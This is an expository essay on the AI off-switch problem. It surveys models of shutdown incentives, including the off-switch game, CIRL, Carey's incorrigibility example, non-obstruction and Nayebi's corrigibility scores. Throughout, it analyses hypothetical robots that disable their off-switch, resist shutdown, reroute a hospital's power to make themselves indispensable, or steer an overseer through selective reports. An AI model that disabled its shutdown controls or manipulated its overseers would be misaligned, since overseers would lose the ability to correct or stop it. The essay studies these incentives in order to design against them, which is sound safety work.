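The same reasoning applies to an off-switch. Suppose the overseer in Case A can't tell a good task from a bad one. They will let the robot run whether or not they have a switch, with an expected value of 2. But if they have a switch and the task turns out to be bad, people can blame them for not using it. The expected shortfall is 0.4 × 10 = 4, so having the switch is worth 2 − 4K to them, compared with 2 without it. An overseer who expects any blame would therefore rather not have the switch. One who can always recognise a bad task expects no blame and values the switch as before.

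In Cheung and Wang's model, scrutiny affects which menu someone wants but never what they choose from it. Two overseers with the same information could use the switch in the same way even though only one of them wanted to have it, so watching them choose from menus wouldn't reveal the difference. The model also keeps part of the preference for flexibility, because adding an item never makes a menu worse if, in each state, something already on the menu is at least as good. Such an item can still be a useful compromise when the person is unsure of the state, and it gives critics no better alternative to cite than they already had.

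### Whose options does the agent value?

An agent that satisfies Kreps's second condition never ranks a menu lower because an option has been added to it. Whether this is a good property for an agent that should preserve its off-switch depends entirely on whose options the agent is ranking.

Suppose a technician offers to install a bypass that lets a robot override its off-switch. When asked to stop, the robot could then comply or resist, whereas before it could only comply. If the robot's ranking of its own menus satisfies Kreps's conditions, it will not object to the bypass, and it will strictly prefer to have it if there is any state in which it would rather resist. But if the robot applies the same conditions to its overseer's menus, it has no reason to want the bypass, because an overseer who could reliably choose between "run" and "stop" may be left with only "run". A preference for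 flexibility can therefore lead a robot to protect its off-switch or to bypass it, depending on whose menus it ranks.

A robot with Gul and Pesendorfer's preferences might make a sacrifice to avoid the bypass. With the numbers above, it would give up 3 units to be unable to resist. This behaviour is useful, but it happens only because resisting tempts the robot. If resisting didn't tempt it (v = 0 for both options), it would value {comply} and {comply, resist} equally, at 5. It would obey any request to stop, but it would let the technician install the bypass for the smallest gain in output, as would the indifferent agent of Soares and colleagues.

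In the usual interpretation of all three theorems, the agent that ranks the menus also chooses from them later. If a robot ranks the menus and a human chooses from them, the robot has to predict the human's choice. Gul and Pesendorfer point out that their agents without self-control behave like those in an older model by Robert Strotz, in which a person's present and future selves want different things. The present self predicts what the future self will choose and evaluates that choice by the present self's preferences. The formula stays the same if another person makes the later choice.

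Suppose a robot values running at 10 and stopping at 0, and expects its overseer to press the button. It then values the menu {run} at 10 and {run, stop} at 0, so it prefers the smaller menu. The overseer's wish to stop the robot plays the same role in the formula as the craving for a hamburger, and disconnecting the switch corresponds to choosing the vegetarian restaurant. A preference for commitment can therefore describe either a robot that gives up its own ability to resist shutdown or one that removes its overseer's ability to shut it down.

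Recent theoretical work also separates the agent that ranks menus from the one that chooses from them. *Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) takes as data a principal's preferences over menus from which another agent will choose, and gives axioms for those preferences. The principal may prefer to remove options. In *Choice via Dual Ownership* (2026), a rule assigns each menu to one of two agents, and that agent picks the option it likes best.

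A rule that lets the menu determine which agent chooses could produce menu-dependent choices even though neither agent has menu-dependent preferences. Suppose a robot chooses its own work plan unless it can disconnect its switch, in which case its overseer chooses. The robot prefers the brisk plan and the overseer prefers the careful one. The robot therefore chooses the brisk plan when only the two plans are available, but the overseer chooses the careful one when disconnecting is also possible. Someone who didn't know about the rule would see a violation of the contraction condition.

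## Shutdown when the human makes the later choice

When its overseer makes the later choice, a robot may not get the best available option. The value of an off-switch to the robot therefore depends on how well the overseer chooses.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled this situation. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human, U, is uncertain. The robot moves first and has three options:

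1. It can act at once without giving the human a say, for example by disabling its off-switch.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can tell the human what it plans to do and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

The robot's goal is to maximise the human's utility, so both get the same payoff: U if the action goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't. Waiting is free. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's incentive to wait is

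Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0},

where E means the expected value and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of acting or switching off, whichever is better.

A rational human allows the action if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ is then never negative, and that it is positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Δ equals the smaller of the expected gain from good actions and the expected loss from bad ones. In Case A the gain is 6 and the loss is 4, so Δ is 4, the same value for the switch as before.

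This robot is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. Its utility depends only on whether the action goes ahead and how good the action is, not on whether anyone could have stopped it. The robot keeps the switch because the human's decision depends on U, so a press is evidence that the action is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with a lightning strike, which could also stop the robot but does not depend on U. If the human pressed the switch at random, waiting could never be better than both acting and switching off.

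The game is a simple case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone values from what they do. In CIRL, a human and a robot share a reward function that only the human knows, so the robot has to learn about it from the human's behaviour. This gives the robot a reason to defer without any special reward for deferring. A CIRL robot in Case A would give up almost 4 units to keep its switch, whereas the indifferent agent of Soares and colleagues would give up nothing.

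### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the robot believes that its task is good with probability p, and that the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the task is good or bad. Using the payoffs from Case A:

- Acting is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.
- Waiting is worth 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e.

Waiting is therefore better than acting only if e is less than 1 − p, and better than switching off if e is less than p. In Case A, p is 0.6, so the robot should wait as long as the human errs less than 40% of the time. If the robot is 95% sure that its task is good, it should wait only if the human errs less than 5% of the time.

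A human who errs 10% of the time is quite reliable, but the second robot would do better to act without them, since acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 8.5. If it waits, there is a 4.5% chance that the human will stop a bad task and save 10 units, and a 9.5% chance that they will stop a good one and lose 10.

The value of the switch falls as the robot becomes more confident. With a perfect human, waiting is worth 10(1 − p) more than acting, which is 4 units when p is 0.6, half a unit when p is 0.95, and nothing when p is 1. A robot that is certain of its task gains nothing by waiting for a perfect human and has a reason not to wait for an imperfect one, so it would disconnect the switch in Case B.

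We get the same threshold if we ask what the robot would believe after a press. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the task is good given a press is pe / [pe + (1 − p)(1 − e)], which is below one half exactly when e is less than 1 − p. So the robot wants to keep the switch only if a press would change its mind. If p is 0.95 and e is 0.1, the robot would still assign a probability of 68% to the task being good after a press.

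The threshold also depends on the stakes. Suppose a bad task loses 500 units instead of 10, and the robot is 99% sure that its task is good. Acting is worth 9.9 − 5 = 4.9. Waiting for a human who errs 10% of the time is worth 8.91 − 0.5 = 8.41. So even a very confident robot can want an off-switch if it recognises how bad its rare mistakes would be.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the robot less confident than it should be loses value. If a robot is right to be 95% sure and its designers lower this to 60%, it will wait for the human who errs 10% of the time and lose half a unit on average. In their simulations, the human did best when the robot was exactly as uncertain as its evidence warranted. The loss from making the robot wait also grew with the number of actions it had to choose from. Sometimes the robot clearly shouldn't wait. Their example is a self-driving car taking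 a lone toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off-switch.

### The human's choice replaces the maximum

To adapt Kreps's formula to a menu from which someone else will choose, we replace the best item in each state with the one that this person will choose:

V(A) = the sum, over all states s, of U(c(A, s), s),

where c(A, s) is the human's choice from menu A in state s. If the human sometimes errs, we take the average over their possible choices. For Case A, this gives the following values for the menu {run, stop}:

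| Human's error rate | Good task | Bad task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 20% | 4.8 | −0.8 | 4 |
| 40% | 3.6 | −1.6 | 2 |
| 50% | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The menu {run} is worth 2 at any error rate, because the human has nothing to decide. At an error rate of 50%, the larger menu is worse than the smaller one it contains, so the robot's ranking violates Kreps's second condition.

This ranking of menus depends only on the utilities of outcomes and a prediction of what the human will do. A robot that follows the formula may seem to value the human's freedom to choose, but it will try to take that freedom away when it starts to expect worse choices.

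### Different kinds of mistake

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) replaces the simplification of a single human error rate with separate rates for good and bad actions, and allows the robot to have any beliefs about U. The robot's best choice then depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good and if it is bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. The robot should act without asking if it expects to lose more from the human stopping good actions than it would save from the human stopping bad ones.

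Whether a confident robot keeps its off switch depends heavily on the type of mistake its overseer makes. For the robot that is 95% sure of its task, acting is worth 9. Waiting is worth 8.55 under a nervous overseer who stops every bad task and 10% of good ones, and 9.25 under an inattentive overseer who allows every good task and misses half of the bad ones. The robot would therefore keep the switch for the inattentive overseer and disable it for the nervous one, although most people would want the nervous one in charge of a dangerous machine.

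Wängberg and colleagues turned the problem into a standard game by treating a human who errs as someone trying to minimise their own utility. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* that this is artificial. The objection doesn't affect the arithmetic, because with only two options any mistake means choosing the worse one, but it does draw attention to why people make mistakes.

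In one of the models that Benavoli and colleagues use instead, the human perceives each option's value with some random noise and chooses the one that seems better. If the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 10 units, they will choose wrongly about 46% of the time when the options differ by 1 unit, 16% when they differ by 10, and 0.1% when they differ by 30. Most of their mistakes are therefore between options of similar value and lose little, so the robot has more reason to wait than one would expect from their overall error rate. This reasoning doesn't apply to the toddler, who may be just as confused by a serious danger as by a small one.

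Benavoli and colleagues confirmed that a robot should always defer to a rational human. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot will defer only if it represents its uncertainty about what the human wants, so learning a single best guess from human choices is not enough.

The same three researchers identified a further problem in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025). People who train AI systems often ask someone to pick the better of two answers, even if that person finds them impossible to compare. If asked again, the person may pick the other one. A system that assumes complete preferences treats this switch as a mistake. An overseer who is forced to choose between a faster plan and a quieter one may therefore seem unreliable, which weakens the robot's reason to defer to them. The researchers propose letting people answer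 that they can't compare the options.

### Learning from the human and obeying them

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions whether the robot should expect to gain by deferring. He uses Stuart Russell's example of Rob, an AI assistant considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance Alice will approve, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected value of 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, the expected values are 40 for booking at once and 40.5 for asking.

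Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the robot's reason for waiting to a result that I. J. Good proved in 1967. An agent that maximises expected utility should never expect to do worse by getting free information before it decides. Neth points out that this result requires the agent to be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable, and a sophisticated robot would know that its updating might go wrong. The result can also fail for agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes or lack precise probabilities, although designers may have good reasons to build such agents.

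These problems don't matter if the human is never wrong and pressing the button physically stops the robot. If the task is good, waiting and acting both give 10. If it is bad, waiting gives 0 and acting gives −10. Waiting is at least as good in either case, so the robot doesn't need precise probabilities to prefer it. Because the human makes the decision, the robot doesn't need to update its beliefs either. Neth's first argument is stronger when the human may be wrong, or when the robot has to be persuaded to stop.

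His second argument applies even to a robot that satisfies all of Good's assumptions. Rob may mishear Alice even if she knows exactly what she wants. In the example with the range from −10 to 90, suppose Rob has a small chance m of hearing "yes" as "no" or the reverse. Asking and then obeying is worth 40.5 − 41m, so Rob should book without asking if m is more than about 1.2%.

This is consistent with Good's result, because obeying someone is different from learning from them. Hearing Alice's answer can't make Rob expect to do worse if Rob is free to ignore it. If Rob mishears 2% of answers, a "no" is too weak as evidence to outweigh its earlier confidence, so it should still book the hotel. The off-switch game combines the evidence with a commitment to obey, and Rob may want the evidence without the commitment.

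Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their model, in which the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with another source might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. In Case A, a test that always distinguished good tasks from bad ones would be worth 6, while waiting for a human who errs 10% of the time is worth 5.

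### What only the robot knows

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a robot may have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human who shares its goal.

In their main example, someone wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The code for deleting the files is either legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has the following payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

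| Version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the human should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. When asked, the human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, but the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The human can now infer from being asked that the code is modern, which they couldn't do if the assistant always asked.

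The assistant can always defer if the human knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In another version of the example, the human sees only the first digit of the version number, and the assistant does best by always asking. If the human can also tell version 1.0 from version 1.1, the assistant does best by running one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

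One solution is for the assistant to tell the human what it knows. Garber and colleagues show that this works if the assistant can report everything it has observed, because it can then always defer to the human. Limited communication may not be enough, and letting the assistant send one additional message can make it defer less often.

In these examples, the human is better off on average when the assistant bypasses them, so one could argue that nothing has gone wrong, provided that both have the right model of the situation. But it is hard to tell from the outside whether an assistant doesn't ask because it knows something useful or because it is overconfident.

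### A robot with the wrong model

The value p is the robot's own estimate. Suppose 60% of tasks are good, but the robot thinks that 99% are, and the human errs 10% of the time. The robot expects to get 9.8 by acting and 8.9 by waiting, so its overestimate leads it to disable the switch. Acting will actually give it 2 on average, while waiting would have given it 5.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) makes this objection with an example of a robot that may have a programming error. In this game, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which, and they can tell the robot what to do. There is a 10% chance that the robot's reward function contains a sign error, so that it mistakes the −50 for 54. A robot with this error expects at least 2 from the risky action and takes it whatever the human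 says. This creates a 5% chance of losing 50, which is an average loss of 2.5. The game can't be worth playing, because the human never gains more than 2.

Letting the human tell the robot to shut down doesn't help. The faulty robot may learn from the instruction that the human's values are of the second kind, but its reward function then makes the risky action look even better. Carey found that hard-coding the robot to obey shutdown instructions does help, because the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, for an average payoff of 0.9. However, if the faulty robot can avoid the situations in which the instruction works, it will, and the game becomes a losing one again.

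Supporters of CIRL could reply that the robot should also be uncertain about whether its reward function contains errors. A shutdown instruction would then be evidence of an error. Carey answers that the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and no realistic system can reason about all possible worlds and values. People also want an off-switch for when the rest of the design has failed. He would prefer to rely on one small module that engineers can verify.

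*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that human override is a disadvantage to an agent with a settled goal, but it makes an exception for CIRL agents under similar conditions. The agent's uncertainty about its goal must be well founded, and it must have a correct model of humans as the source of that goal. Carey's faulty robot fails the second requirement because it listens to the right person but misunderstands them.

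Another approach specifies what the robot must do without relying on its reasons. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions. First, it shuts down when asked. Second, it ensures that the human will ask whenever they would expect to be better off without it, so it can't mislead them about its plans. Third, shutting it down doesn't leave the human worse off on average than a neutral baseline. Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent does no harm on average, whatever its goals.

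The last condition is meant to stop an agent from making itself indispensable. For example, a robot could leave its off-switch connected but reroute a hospital's power supply through its own circuits. The overseer would still have a menu of "run" and "stop", but "stop" would now cut the power to the wards.

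## Valuing the human's options for their own sake

In Case B, where nobody will use the switch, a robot playing the off-switch game would disconnect it. A robot that accepts 9 units instead of 10 to keep the switch must value its overseer's options in some other way. Economists who study freedom of choice have tried to define such a value for people, and we can apply their definitions to a robot that ranks its overseer's menus.

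Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives the example of Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. If we value a menu by its best item, it makes no difference whether Jill can choose among many careers or can only become an engineer, since she becomes an engineer either way. Many people would still say that the wider choice makes her freer, and that this matters. The overseer in Case B is in a similar position, because they will let the robot run whether or not they could stop it.

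### Counting options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a way to rank menus by the freedom they offer, without considering what the person wants. Besides transitivity, they proposed three conditions:

1. All menus with only one option offer the same freedom.
2. A menu with two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change how they rank, and neither does removing an option that both contain.

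Only one ranking meets all three. The menu with more options is better, and menus with the same number of options tie.

The conditions make menus of the same size tie. The menus {run} and {stop} tie by the first condition, so {run, slow} and {stop, slow} tie by the third, and we can keep adding the same options to both. Replacing one option with another therefore never matters, and a series of replacements turns any menu into any other of the same size. A larger menu is better because {run, stop} beats {run} by the second condition, and we can again add the same options to both. Pattanaik and Xu concluded that their conditions leave only the "naive principle of simply counting".

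Counting the overseer's options works in Case B. Suppose a robot values each option as much as 2 units of output. Keeping the switch connected is worth 9 + 4 = 13, and disconnecting it is worth 10 + 2 = 12, so the robot keeps it connected.

The same robot behaves badly in other cases. If each off-button counts as a separate option, it will give up as much as 8 units of output to go from one button to five, although the extra buttons let the overseer do nothing new. It would also replace the off-switch with a dial that has three speeds and no off position, because it values three options above two. If the control lever is about to jam, the robot will let it jam on "run", because {run} ties with {stop} as a set of options and running produces more. Most people would prefer the lever to jam on "stop", since they would rather have a machine they can't start than one they can't stop.

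Foster weakened the conditions to find out which one produces this result. Under the weaker conditions, an extra option never reduces freedom but need not increase it, and adding the same option to two menus can turn a strict ranking into a tie but never reverse it. The only rankings left are those that count options up to some limit and ignore any beyond it. So the result is mostly due to the condition that all one-option menus tie. A limit of two would stop the robot from collecting buttons, but the robot would then value its overseer's choice between two speeds as much as a choice between running and stopping.

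One could reply that five buttons with the same effect are one option. *Freedom of Opportunity* (Ryan, 2012) describes a later proposal by Pattanaik and Xu that sorts the options into groups, as large as possible, whose members are all similar to each other, and then counts the groups. The five buttons then count as one option, but somebody has to decide which options are similar. Suppose a machine can run at 0%, 5% or 100% of full speed, and speeds within ten percentage points of each other count as similar. The 0% and 5% settings form one group, and the 100% setting forms another. If the robot removes the 0% setting, there are still two groups, so measured freedom stays the same even though the overseer can no longer stop the machine completely.

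Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, also considers the range that the options span. An option adds to this range only if it doesn't lie between two others. This would protect the 0% setting, but only because "off" happens to lie at the end of the scale.

### Options that someone might reasonably want

Sen objected that counting options ignores how good they are. Someone choosing among a bad, an awful and a gruesome option has as many options as someone choosing among a good, an excellent and a superb one, but it would be odd to call them equally free. Counting would also rank an overseer who can let a robot run, drive it into a wall or set it on fire above one who can let it run or stop it.

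Sen concluded that a measure of freedom must take preferences into account. We can't just use the overseer's actual preferences, because the overseer in Case B wants the robot to run, so by their own preferences the option to stop it is worth nothing. A possible compromise is to consider a range of preferences the overseer might reasonably have had.

Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, call an option essential to a menu if the menu offers less freedom without it. In one version, an option is essential if it is the best on the menu according to at least one preference in a reference set. The set might contain one person's different points of view, the preferences of everybody in a society, or all the preferences a reasonable person could have. Romero-Medina similarly counts only the options a reasonable person could select.

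A reasonable overseer might want the robot to run, or to stop if the task looked dangerous, but wouldn't drive it into a wall if they could stop it. Someone who is indifferent between five duplicate buttons considers all of them best, so all five would count. Puppe and Xu avoid this by using preferences without ties. If every preference in the set puts the same button first, the other four don't count.

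To compare two menus, Puppe and Xu combine them, find the essential options in the combined menu, and see which original menu has more of them. The menu {run, stop} now beats the menu with the wall and the fire by two essential options to one. But {run} still ties with {stop}, because each option is best according to some reasonable preference.

The rule can also rank menus in a circle. We can adapt Puppe and Xu's example to a machine with three kinds of control:

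- a full stop;
- three partial brakes, which nobody would want if they could use the full stop;
- two other controls, for the speed and the task, which are always worth having.

The three brakes rank above the two other controls by three to two, and the two other controls rank above the full stop by two to one. But the full stop ranks above the three brakes by one to zero, because the brakes are not essential when the full stop is available. This ranking is cyclic, so no assignment of numbers to menus can represent it. Puppe and Xu show that their rule is transitive only in very restricted cases, and conclude that a good ranking needs more information.

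Foster discusses an alternative that ranks one menu at least as high as another if, under every preference in the set, its best option is at least as good as the other menu's best option. This ranking can't go in a circle, but it leaves {run} and {stop} unranked because some preferences rank running higher and others rank stopping higher. Kenneth Arrow completed the ranking by giving each preference a probability and adding up the values of a menu's best options, weighted by those probabilities. The result is Kreps's formula with possible preferences as the states.

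For example, we could give a weight of 0.8 to an overseer who values running at 10 and a weight of 0.2 to one who values it at −10, with stopping worth 0 to both. The menu {run, stop} is then worth 8, {run} is worth 6 and {stop} is worth 0. The switch adds 2, which is more than the 1 unit it takes away in Case B.

In Case A, similar numbers represented the robot's beliefs. Here the designers can fix the weight at 0.2 because wanting to stop a machine is reasonable, whatever the evidence about this task. The robot then keeps its switch even when it is certain that nobody will press it.

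### What people could achieve

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner applied a similar idea to everything an AI system does. His essay *Non-Obstruction* (2020) compares what happens if people switch the system on with what happens if they leave it off. For each goal a person might have, we ask how fully they would achieve it in each case. The system is non-obstructive for a set of goals if switching it on doesn't make the person worse off by any goal in the set.

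Suppose a factory can make 4 units without its robot, and that its overseer might want either output or quiet. The numbers show how much each possible overseer would achieve:

| Overseer's goal | Robot off | Robot on, switch connected | Robot on, switch disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| Quiet | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Disconnecting the switch would obstruct an overseer who wanted quiet, so a non-obstructive robot keeps the switch connected even if it knows the actual overseer wants output. Because the test applies to each goal separately, no amount of extra output can compensate for obstructing the goal of quiet.

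The test depends on which goals are in the set. The set can't include every conceivable goal, because someone might want the factory never to use a robot, and no robot could satisfy them while switched on. Somebody must again decide which goals are reasonable. Turner also treats corrigibility as a means to non-obstruction. A robot that could reliably tell when people wanted quiet, and stopped by itself, would pass the test without any switch.

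*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes that AI systems should increase people's power. It measures a person's power by how well they could achieve a wide variety of goals they might have, given the limits of human reasoning. It then combines the results for different people into a score that inequality lowers. The system favours actions that score well but doesn't always take the one that scores highest.

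A total of this kind allows trade-offs that non-obstruction rules out. Suppose an overseer has a 50% chance of achieving each of ten goals, one of which is to stop the robot. If the robot disconnects its switch but provides tools that raise the chance of achieving each of the other nine goals to 60%, the sum of the chances rises from 5 to 5.4. Heitzig and Potham's formula is more complicated than a sum, so the gain required would differ, but a large enough gain elsewhere could still make up for the loss of the switch. To prevent this, the designers would have to give the switch special protection.

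### Five separate scores

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the switch a score of its own. He adds messages to the partially observable off-switch game of Garber and colleagues, so the assistant can tell the human something before it acts, waits or switches itself off. It receives five scores:

| Score | How it works | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Waiting earns 1; acting without asking or switching itself off earns −1 | −1 or 1 |
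| Switch access | Any change in the probability that the switch works counts against it | −1 to 0 |
| Truthfulness | It earns 1 if every sentence in its message is true, and −1 otherwise | −1 or 1 |
| Low impact | Any change in a set of other measures, such as whether the power supply still works, counts against it | −1 to 0 |
| Task | It earns the value of the result | −B to B |

The assistant maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights a₁ to a₅ in decreasing order. Nayebi wants the ranking to be lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary, where a later letter matters only if all the earlier ones are the same. He therefore requires certain gaps between the weights:

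- a₁ > a₃ + a₄/2 + B × a₅
- a₃ > a₄/2 + B × a₅
- a₄ > (2B/m) × a₅

Here m is the size of the smallest impact penalty above zero. If B is 1 and m is 0.5, the weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy all three conditions.

With these weights, an assistant that waits but does as badly as possible on truthfulness, impact and the task scores 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2. One that acts without asking but does as well as possible on everything else scores −10 + 6 + 1 = −3, so waiting is always better. An assistant that waits should also tell the truth, since its worst score with a true message is 10 and its best with a false one is 5. If it waits and tells the truth, it should choose an action with no impact, which scores at least 15, over one with any impact, which scores at most 14.5.

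Nayebi's first theorem is that, in a single round, the best policy is always to wait, leave the switch alone, tell the truth and avoid side effects, and then to do the task as well as possible within those limits. This holds however often the human makes mistakes and whatever each side knows. In Garber and colleagues' example of deleting files, the assistant did best by sometimes running the code without asking, for an average payoff of 1.75. Nayebi's assistant always asks, but it can also tell the human which code it has, so the human always makes the right decision and the average payoff is 2.

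Deference doesn't guarantee a good result, though. In one of Nayebi's examples, the task is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1, but the human approves everything, so the human loses 2 even though the assistant is perfectly corrigible. To prove that people benefit on average, Nayebi adds Carey and Everitt's conditions and assumes that the human refuses whenever the evidence suggests that the task is worse than shutting down.

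### One number or five

Nayebi also proves that, in certain environments, an agent maximising a single reward can't meet all of Soares and colleagues' requirements. His own design maximises a weighted sum of five scores, which is also a single number. In a later workshop version, he says the design escapes this result because the gaps between the weights make the safety scores dominate the task score. The proof also depends on assuming that the single reward is zero after a shutdown and positive in catastrophes, and that tampering with the reward yields more of it than anything else the agent could do. A reward that depends on deference and the switch need not have these features.

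In a simpler version, a robot has only two scores. Its task score is its output divided by 10, which lies between 0 and 1, and its switch score is 1 if the switch works and 0 if it doesn't. The robot maximises the task score plus twice the switch score.

| State | Task score | Switch score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units, switch connected | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 units, switch connected | 0.9 | 1 | 2.9 |
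| No output, switch connected | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 units, switch disconnected | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The total is an ordinary utility function over states that record whether the switch works, like the earlier function that added 2 to the output for a connected switch. Here, though, the task score is bounded, so no amount of output can make up for losing the switch.

It is also not truly lexicographic, because the robot will sometimes risk breaking the switch to produce more. Suppose a plan will produce 10 units but has a 30% chance of breaking the switch, while doing nothing is safe and produces nothing. The plan is worth 1 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.4 and doing nothing is worth 2, so the robot chooses the plan. A robot with a truly lexicographic preference would refuse even a one-in-a-billion risk, however much it could produce by taking it. Such a preference violates the continuity condition, and no single number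 can represent it.

A larger weight makes the robot take fewer risks. It needs a weight of at least 1,000 to refuse every plan with a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking the switch. The weight therefore determines how much the robot will give up to preserve its shutdown behaviour, a question Soares and colleagues left open.

This problem doesn't come up in Nayebi's single-round game, because he assumes that waiting never affects the switch. The assistant can disable the switch only by acting without asking, which the deference score already prevents. This is why a₂, the weight on switch access, appears in none of the three conditions. The first theorem would hold without the switch score. It would be needed only if work the human had approved could damage the switch.

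Nayebi's measure of switch access also discourages repairs. It penalises any change, so the assistant loses as many points for mending a broken switch as for breaking a working one. The two versions of his paper differ on preventive maintenance. In the 2025 version, the assistant compares the switch with its present condition, so it loses points if it lets a working switch fail. In the workshop version, it compares the result with what would have happened if it had done nothing, so it loses points if it prevents an impending failure. Nayebi points out that penalising changes stops the assistant from accumulating options, but it also removes any reason to repair the switch, and repairing it was one of Soares and colleagues' original requirements.

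The simpler robot with two scores does better here. It gains 2 by fixing a broken switch and gains nothing from a second button, since the score is 1 as long as the switch works. However, it would resist an overseer who wanted to remove the switch for a good reason.

### Learned scores and longer tasks

In practice, an AI system would have to learn these scores from examples. Nayebi's second theorem limits how often mistakes in learning can cause failures. It uses three margins, which are the smallest differences between safe and unsafe behaviour in the calculations above: 1 for waiting, 5 for telling the truth and 0.5 for low impact. The probability that the assistant fails in any of these ways is at most

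(planning error + 4 × learning error) × (1/1 + 1/5 + 1/0.5).

If both errors are 0.01, the limit is 0.05 × 3.2 = 16%. If both are 0.1, the formula gives 160%, so it sets no useful limit. Increasing the weights widens the margins but also magnifies any mistakes in the scores.

The theorem assumes more than it may seem to. The abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but the proof requires the learned total to be close to the true one in every possible history. If the learned total is exactly right in 9,999 histories out of 10,000 and wrong by 1 in the last, the mean-squared error is only 0.0001, but the error the theorem uses is 1. The planning error is how far the assistant's behaviour falls short of the best possible according to the *true* scores, so assuming that it is small already assumes that the assistant learned roughly the right thing.

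Nayebi's third theorem covers tasks with several rounds, in which the assistant might misbehave now to get higher scores later. It assumes that the value of a score is multiplied by a discount factor γ for each round of delay. If R is the largest total possible in one round, every margin must be greater than 2Rγ/(1 − γ). Nayebi says that designers can achieve this with large enough weights if γ is below one third in the most favourable case. The order of the weights makes the real limit stricter, because the margin for low impact is always less than a₄, while R is more than 4 × a₄. This means γ must be below 1/9, so the assistant must value a score two rounds away less than 2% as much as an immediate one.

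For larger values of γ, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards. But if the same cap applies to every round, it also shrinks the margins, so capping can't help once γ reaches one half. The limit on failures also becomes weaker as the task gets longer. When γ is 0.1, the limit is 111 times as large for three rounds as for one, ignoring the other changes. We therefore learn little from the third theorem about assistants that plan far ahead, which have the most to gain from disabling a switch.

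Nayebi also considers what happens if someone tampers with the assistant. No program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever stop being corrigible, because such a program could also tell whether any other program ever finishes running, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible. But it is feasible to check whether an agent stays corrigible for a fixed number of steps.

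### A working switch that nobody presses

An overseer can have a working off-switch and still have little control. Foster describes three ways of interfering with Jill's choice of career. Society could remove engineering from her options, people in her village could pressure her into wanting something else, or an official could choose for her. Disconnecting an off-switch is like removing engineering from her options, but a robot could also influence what its overseer wants or believes.

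Suppose a robot can truthfully report to its overseer either that output has been above target all week or that a bearing is overheating. The overseer will stop the robot with a probability of 10% after the first report, 60% after the second, and 20% if the robot sends no report.

Measures of freedom that compare menus can't distinguish between the reports, because the overseer can choose "run" or "stop" in either case. The same holds whether the measures count all the options or only those a reasonable person might want. Foster separates the fairness of the process from the range of options, and these measures cover only the range.

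Non-obstruction can capture the difference, because it depends on what people would actually do. An overseer who wants to avoid damage would avoid it if the robot were off. If the robot's cheerful report leads them to leave it on and the bearing then fails, the robot has obstructed them. But the robot has to predict people's responses correctly. If it wrongly expects everyone to inspect the bearings themselves, it will see nothing wrong with the report.

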